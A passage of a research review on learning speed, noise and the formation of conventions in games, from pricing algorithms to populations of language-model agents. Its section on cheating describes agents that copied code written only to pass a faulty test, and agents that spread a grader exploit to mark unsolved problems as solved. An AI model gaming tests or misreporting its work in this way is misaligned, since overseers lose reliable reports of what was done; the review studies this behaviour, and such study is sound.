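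Kamp and Fish prove that, under their conditions, the firm and the candidate settle on the smallest of three starting values: the firm's first offer, the candidate's first acceptance threshold, and a reference value built into the candidate's algorithm. If these are 50, 20 and 40 per cent, the candidate ends up with 20 per cent. A candidate who rejects a low offer gets nothing, and so learns to accept less. The firm learns to offer no more than it has to.

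In a version with two rounds of bargaining, a candidate who rejects the first offer can make a counter-offer. Kamp and Fish give an example in which a firm starts by offering half to each of two candidates. If shares come in steps of one sixteenth, one candidate can end up with 1/16 and the other with 15/16. The candidates have the same role and algorithm, and differ only in their initial strategies. The outcome also depends on what the algorithm does when several strategies have performed equally well.

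These results concern pairs of learners and match neither the Red King nor the Red Queen effect, but they show that unequal treatment is still possible when a programmer gives every algorithm the same learning rate. If candidates from one group tend to start with lower demands, perhaps because of earlier experience, identical algorithms can turn that difference into a lasting pay gap.

### Slow, steady and noisy

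It is easy to confuse three ways in which a learner can be hard to influence:

- A slow learner changes its behaviour only a little after each result.
- A steady learner keeps choosing the same action.
- A noisy learner may change often, but its changes depend only weakly on payoffs.

In the battle of the sexes, the slower algorithm kept choosing almost at random while its opponent settled on an action. Its slowness therefore didn't commit it to an action that its opponent had to accommodate, whereas Schelling's driver without a steering wheel is committed to going straight. A long memory can make a learner's choices steadier, as it does in Young's memory theorem.

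Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied the effect of noise. In their model, two players repeat a game, and at each step one of them compares the current payoff with what the other action would have paid. The player then switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gain))

where the gain is how much more the other action would have paid, and β is the player's payoff sensitivity. A player with a β of zero tosses a coin. A player with a very high β almost always chooses the better action.

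In one example, they used a snowdrift game with these payoffs:

| | Yield | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 1, 1 | **0.1, 1.5** |
| **Insist** | **1.5, 0.1** | 0, 0 |

One player had a sensitivity of 2 and the other a sensitivity of 16. The player with the lower sensitivity, whose choices were noisier, earned more. Suppose this player is yielding and gets 0.1 while the other insists and gets 1.5. The noisy player would lose only 0.1 by insisting, so they switch 45 per cent of the times they reconsider. Both players then get nothing, and the sensitive player usually responds by yielding, which gives the noisy player 1.5. The noisy player would now lose 0.5 by yielding, so they switch back only 27 per cent of the times they reconsider.

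Solving the model for this example gives average payoffs of 0.74 for the noisy player and 0.63 for the sensitive one. If both players were equally sensitive, each would earn 0.73, so the noisy player's noise raises its own payoff by only about 0.01 and lowers the other player's by about 0.10. Couto and colleagues also found that each player does best when its sensitivity is the opposite of its opponent's. If both are noisy, they fail to coordinate too often.

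Couto and colleagues point out a parallel with the Red King effect, since the less responsive side gains in both cases. The parallel is limited, as a comparison not in their paper shows. Among snowdrift games, they find a lasting advantage from noise where a player loses more by leaving the better arrangement than by leaving the worse one. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, these losses are 2 − k and 1, so the condition holds when k is below 1, which is also when the faster side has the advantage.

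The table compares the two drivers in the snowdrift, where k is 1.5, with the example above. The third row assumes an extremely fast opponent and a random starting point. The last two rows use sensitivities of 2 and 16.

| | Drivers in the snowdrift | Couto and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving the better arrangement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of leaving the worse arrangement | 1 | 0.1 |
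| Slow side's chance of its preferred arrangement | 67% | 17% |
| Noisy player's average payoff | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Sensitive player's average payoff | 1.63 | 0.63 |

Being slow helps a player in the drivers' game but not in the other game, and the reverse is true of being noisy. Slowness affects which arrangement the players reach first, whereas noise matters after they have settled, because it makes a player leave one arrangement more readily than the other. A slow learner and a noisy learner can therefore both be called "less reactive" and yet have opposite prospects in the same game.

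Couto and colleagues also let sensitivity evolve in a large population whose members play each other in pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it usually kept rising. In the snowdrift example, it stopped rising at about 5.6, because more sensitive players spent too much time in the arrangement that gave them a lower payoff. In a stag hunt, the population split into members who chose almost at random and members who responded accurately to their partners, which raised the average payoff. The researchers found that sensitivity could also stop rising under four other learning rules, so the advantage of noise is not limited to one rule.

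The learning still takes place between individual players. In a pair, each player sees only the other's choice, so one odd choice can make the other player change behavior completely. Similar patterns also appeared in games with three players. But if members of two large groups met at random, most of the noise in one group's choices would average out, and members of the other group would face a nearly constant mixture of actions. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a large group of noisy learners to gain an advantage over a group of sensitive ones.

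### Recall and the readiness to explore

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) also finds that being ready to leave a poor arrangement can help a player. In the model, each player holds beliefs about the others' strategies, responds to those beliefs for a long period, and then tests whether they fit what happened. Players replace beliefs that fail the test. They also occasionally explore by replacing beliefs that pass, but do so less often when they are doing well.

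When exploration and testing errors are very rare, the players in the long run spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria where the lowest payoff is as high as possible. The player with the lowest payoff explores most, so arrangements that give one player a low payoff tend to break down first. If one player is more inclined to explore than the others at the same payoff, the process can favour that player.

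In the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 1 and 0.1, the two equilibria are equally stable if both players explore equally readily, because one player gets 0.1 at each. If the first player instead explores as if each payoff were half as large, the lowest value is 0.1 at that player's preferred equilibrium and 0.05 at the other. This makes the preferred equilibrium more stable, so the first player gets 1 nearly all the time.

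Wang and Wu's result on recall holds because players who can condition their actions on the last six rounds can still use any strategy that needs only five, by ignoring the oldest round. Longer recall therefore adds possible equilibria without removing any, so the highest attainable minimum payoff can stay the same or rise but cannot fall. Everyone recalls the same public history, so this benefit goes to whoever is worst off. In Young's theorem, by contrast, one side gains because its memory is longer than the other's.

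The main application is to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember far enough back and observe one another's output accurately enough, each earns more than the least profitable firm would under ordinary competition. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits, at the expense of their customers, who aren't players in the model.

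These results concern a fixed set of individual players in the very long run. They don't match the Red King or the Red Queen effect, because exploration here is not a faster response to other players' behaviour.

### Firms that choose a learning rate

If speed affects profits, a firm has a reason to choose its algorithm's learning rate strategically. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) analyse two firms whose algorithms set either a high or a low price by gradient ascent. In their example, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and loses 1 if both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3.

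A firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges, so both algorithms eventually reach that price at any learning rate. The firms care about what they earn before then. Cutting the price adds 1 to a firm's profit if its rival's price is high and 2 if its rival's price is low, so each algorithm lowers its price faster once the other has done so. A firm that learns very quickly gains at first by undercutting its rival, but also makes high prices end sooner.

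Suppose both algorithms start by choosing the high price 90 per cent of the time. If one firm has a learning rate of 1, the other earns the most with a rate of about 0.91. When both firms choose their rates strategically, the equilibrium rate, calculated numerically, is about 0.48 for each. High prices then take about twice as long to disappear as they would if both rates were 1. More patient firms choose even lower rates because they care more about later profits.

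The result reverses if undercutting a high-price rival gains at least as much as matching a low-price one. In that case, a faster algorithm never speeds up its rival's price cuts, and usually slows them down. Each firm earns more by learning faster, so there is no equilibrium unless learning speed has an upper limit.

In the first case, both firms gain by learning slowly together, at their customers' expense. This is not a Red King effect, because the game has only one equilibrium, so speed cannot determine which firm gets its preferred one. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues mention ongoing work on coordination games, where different learning rates could select between equilibria. That work would be more directly relevant to the Red King effect, because a firm could then try to get the convention it prefers by choosing its algorithm's speed.

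### Different speeds within one population

Differences in learning speed can determine whether everyone in a population without separate groups ends up with a good or a bad convention. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 learners who all played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raised the other player's by 1. Each strategy consisted of the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated (reciprocity) and the probability of cooperating after the other player defected (forgiveness).

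When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy in which players almost always return cooperation and forgive about half of all defections. Their payoffs were close to 0.5 per round, nearly the highest that everyone could earn at once.

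In this game, a player gains from cooperating only if the other player is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. The learners started with random strategies, so on average their partners' behaviour didn't depend on their own. Cooperating therefore left the learners worse off, and they became less forgiving and less reciprocal.

Fast learners soon defected almost all the time. Some slow learners still had high reciprocity when forgiveness had nearly vanished. Cooperating with these slow learners was better than defecting, because they returned cooperation but punished defection. The most reciprocal players became more cooperative first, and the habitual defectors eventually followed. With equal learning rates, too little reciprocity survived for this to happen.

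Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates once forgiveness had disappeared. A population that started with mixed rates still reached cooperation after they gave everyone the same low rate, and one that started with equal rates still ended in defection after they gave its members different rates. Slow learners therefore contributed to cooperation by preserving reciprocity during the early decline.

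Mixed learning speeds also helped cooperation survive disturbances. The researchers ran 500 simulations with mixed learning rates and 500 with equal rates, moving some members of a cooperative population to other strategies in each. Populations with mixed rates always recovered their reciprocity, and populations with equal rates never did. The effect of mixed speeds was less predictable in populations of ten, where chance had more influence on how much reciprocity survived.

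Slow learners here help the population avoid a convention that is worse for everyone. This is neither a Red King nor a Red Queen effect, because everyone approaches the same strategy and neither fast nor slow learners win a larger share. Small random disturbances to the learning process also led a population with equal learning rates to cooperate, although two noisy learners on their own still ended up defecting.

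## Conventions among language-model agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. In the studies below, training ends before the game begins, so the model has no learning rate during play. Before each choice, a separate program gives the model a text, called the prompt, that contains the rules and a record of the agent's recent encounters. An agent's behaviour changes during a game only because this record changes or because the model's output is partly random.

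### The naming game

Most of this research uses the naming game, in which agents have to settle on a name for something although no name is better than another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, let 24 agents choose among ten letters. Each meeting went as follows:

1. The program drew two agents at random.
2. It gave each one the rules, the ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five meetings.
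3. Each agent chose a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50.
5. The program added the meeting to both records.

The prompt described a game with one partner and didn't mention a population. Agents choosing among ten letters at random match one time in ten, so most early meetings failed. The whole population still came to use a single letter with each of the four models tested, which were versions of Llama and Claude from 2023 and 2024. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

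Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even with models that showed no measurable preference in their first choices. To find out why, the researchers followed one model, Llama 3.1, in a game with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty record, it chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. After one success it nearly always repeated its letter, and after one failure it nearly always switched to its partner's, so the choices were still balanced at the second meeting.

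Agents began to favour M on their third choice. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across all the likely records, the share choosing M rose to 56 per cent. M then appeared more often in other agents' records, which made it more likely to succeed. Testing single agents with empty records would have missed this bias.

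### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established letter. To a population that all used the same letter, they added committed agents, which always chose the other one. The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent (a majority), depending on the model and the established letter. In one case, Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the established letter without any committed agents.

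Committed agents would need to make up about 16.5 per cent of a very large population to win everyone over if the other agents had no preference between the letters and chose whichever one most of their last five partners used. This figure comes from a calculation that isn't in the paper. A preference for the new letter lowers the threshold and a preference for the old one raises it, so the wide range of thresholds probably reflects biases like the one between Q and M.

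The committed agents win because they don't adapt, like Schelling's driver without a steering wheel. But they gain nothing by winning, since both letters earn the same number of points. Until the others switch, each committed agent loses 50 points in most meetings instead of gaining 100. The agents are programmed to accept these losses, whereas members of a disadvantaged group who refuse a bad bargain have to choose to accept them.

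### The dispute over data leakage

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing research in their training data. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice after a success. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last name that matched, which makes further matches more likely.

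In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that narrowing the options is a standard part of the naming game and doesn't guarantee agreement across a population. Different pairs succeed first with different letters, so the population would stay divided if every agent kept to its first success, as the models recommended. When asked whether they faced one player or a population, the models always answered one player. The researchers also argue that following a script for reaching a stable convention wouldn't explain why models abandon one when a few agents use another letter.

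The reply is convincing about which letter wins, because nothing in the literature on coordination games favours M over Q. It is less convincing about agreement itself, because a model that has learned from text to copy a partner's successful choice already has a habit that helps agents agree, even if its training text never covered populations. People have such habits too, as Barrie and Törnberg point out with the example of economics students.

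A later control experiment shows that agents can easily seem to negotiate a convention when they only share a habit. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game with 12 small open models. Six agreed as early as the test could detect. Full records survived for five of these six, and in all five the agents matched in each of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, these five still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for every agent and every meeting, so list order can't explain their result.

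The most important part of the exchange for bargaining is a footnote in the reply about informal trials with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. When asked, most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature. Flint Ashery and colleagues had chosen the naming game partly because it has no well-known answer to repeat.

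### Larger groups and longer records

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied population size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible record, and used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run with the model. Interaction could create a preference, or strengthen or reverse an initial one. Given the words "her" and "his", two models settled on "her" and two on "his", although their first choices were nearly the same.

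Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. In one example with GPT-4o, the share of runs won by the favoured word rose from 63 to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent as the population grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Every agent starts with an empty record, so a large population always starts from nearly the same point and settles on the same word. In a small population, a few chance matches can lead to the other word. This effect depends on total population size, whereas the cultural Red King effect depends on the relative size of two groups.

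Agents need a record of past meetings to form a convention in this way. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) report that none of 45 populations without such a record ended in agreement. All 90 comparable populations with a record reached agreement, though some later lost it.

Agreement also depends on who meets whom. When Saab and Abdallah paired agents only with others that had similar preferences, 21 of 189 mixed populations ended in agreement, compared with 78 when they paired agents at random for the same number of meetings. Pairing by similarity kept groups that used different names apart and left some agents without a partner for long periods.

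The effect of a longer record depends on the network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents on eight networks and gave them records of two, five or ten meetings. In decentralised networks, where any two agents are only a few links apart, populations with longer records took longer to settle. In centralised or tightly clustered networks, they settled sooner, but with several names still in use.

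Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that the agents' choices fit a rule called fictitious play, in which a player predicts a partner's next move from past moves and responds to that prediction. Agents in O'Connor's memory model follow much the same rule, which produces a Red King effect in that model because minority members gather evidence about the other group sooner. The finding is therefore encouraging for a test of the effect with language models. However, the agents may have followed the rule because their prompt included an instruction to use their history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed.

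### Comparison with people

Bin Tareaf compared the 12 models with published results from human experiments, including one in which a committed group overturned a convention once it made up between 21 and 25 per cent of the population. The table shows the smallest tested share that was enough to overturn a convention for each model.

| Committed share needed | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 |
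| 30% | 2 |
| 40% | 3 |
| More than 40% | 2 |
| No convention formed | 2 |
| Not tested | 1 |

In other games too, the models resembled people mainly at the start. When they could contribute to a common pool, eight of 11 models started with contributions close to human ones. By the last round none were close, because human contributions decline and most of the models' did not. This suggests that these agents may be poor stand-ins for people in a study of the Red King effect, which depends on how behaviour changes after the first round.

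Bin Tareaf also changed the ultimatum game so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100. The player then scores more by rejecting any offer below 40. Only the one model trained for reasoning did this consistently. Another began to reject offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to how people behave in the ordinary game but loses points in this one. A third accepted every offer, even 10. These models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

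### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Agents can also copy behaviour that breaks their instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one incorrect automatic test, which no correct program could pass. They were told to report impossible tasks and not to write code just to satisfy a test. An agent that wrote such code anyway counted as cheating.

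In most of the experiments, the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Of those working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted cheats in the record to isolate their effect. A single planted cheat marked as accepted raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

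Vaid gives two possible explanations. The word "accepted" may act as permission, and the code itself shows how to pass a test that honest work always fails. Both probably matter. Approval made a difference, since copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record showed that auditors had later withdrawn it. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated.

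In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12 per cent, but warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. In another experiment, agents saw an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation. On the next problem, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't seen one.

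Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind report on 100 agents working on 71 mathematical problems. After the group had solved 37 of them correctly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

Cheating of this kind isn't a convention in the sense used for the demand game. An agent that cheats passes the faulty test whether or not its teammates cheat, so if it stops, it loses no more when they continue than when they stop too. Vaid's experiments show how quickly agents can copy a bad practice, but not that agents would keep to it because others do, as they would with a 6–4 split.

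### What the experiments leave out

In the naming game, both players earn the same from any match, so no convention can favor one group over another. The game therefore cannot show a cultural Red King or Red Queen effect. Flint Ashery and colleagues name unequal payoffs as a subject for future work.

Other studies include a conflict of interest but use individual players rather than populations. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had pairs of agents play the battle of the sexes repeatedly and found that coordination improved over time, by an amount that depended on the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a Nash demand game over 100 tokens.

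*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) is the closest study with unequal groups. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between one member of its own group and one member of another. Chen then let agents keep points and measured how much more they gave to their own group. With three agents in one group and nine in the other, the shared history increased favouritism by 5.8 points in the minority and by 4.3 in the majority. This version used only GPT-4.1 mini.

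Unequal contact may be part of the reason. If agents choose recipients evenly, each of the three minority members receives three allocations from outsiders per round, while each of the nine majority members receives one every three rounds. Chen also found that favouritism grew with the number of rounds played. But recipients couldn't refuse a division or make a demand of their own, so the agents weren't bargaining.

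No study published by late 2026 appears to have examined repeated bargaining among language-model agents in groups of unequal size, so it is unknown whether the cultural Red King effect occurs among them.

### How to test for the effect directly

A test could compare 18 Blue agents and 2 Green ones with ten of each in the 4–5–6 demand game. The total should stay at 20 because population size alone can change which convention wins. Researchers should then repeat the test with demands of 2, 5 and 8, where the theory predicts that a small minority will do better than in equal groups, not worse. If the minority did worse than in equal groups in both games, a trained habit would be a more likely cause than learning speed.

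Many models may ask for half. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons of language models with people and finds that the models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to an equilibrium. In Chen's main experiments, GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies. If nearly all agents start by demanding 5, the groups will stay at the equal split whatever their sizes. The test should therefore include a version without that demand, as in the experiment by Mohseni and colleagues.

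The majority's opening mixture of demands determines whether a very fast minority settles for 4. Researchers could therefore also predict which models should show the effect before running any populations, by giving each model an empty record and measuring its first demands.

Agents need separate records for meetings with Blues and Greens, as in O'Connor's simulations. If they kept only their last five meetings of any kind in a large population with 10 per cent Greens, 59 per cent of Blues would have no Green in their record at any given time. They would be forgetting about Greens as well as learning slowly about them. The researchers could check that unequal contact causes the minority's disadvantage by letting all members of each group share one record of meetings with the other group. Blues and Greens would then have the same amount of evidence, and the disadvantage should shrink or disappear.

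Researchers must also show that the agents learn during the game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests whether language models respond to their circumstances or follow fixed habits by placing a model with five scripted partners. In the demand game, one script could always demand 6 and another always 4. An agent that demands 5 from both isn't responding to its partners, so the theory makes no prediction about it. The paper also warns that a prompt can itself suggest an equal division.

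Disguising the game probably won't remove habits that models learned in training, since Barrie and Törnberg expect models to recognise its structure anyway. But the prompt can leave out the group sizes, so that an agent can't act on anything it has read about minorities. The researchers should also swap the labels between runs, in case a model treats "Blue" and "Green" differently, and use several models, because Bin Tareaf's results varied so much between models.

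Researchers could keep costs down by using the method that Flint and colleagues used for large populations. With three possible demands and a memory of three meetings with the other group, an agent can have only 820 different records. Researchers could measure how often a model makes each demand for each record, use these probabilities to simulate thousands of populations, and check a sample of the results with live agents.
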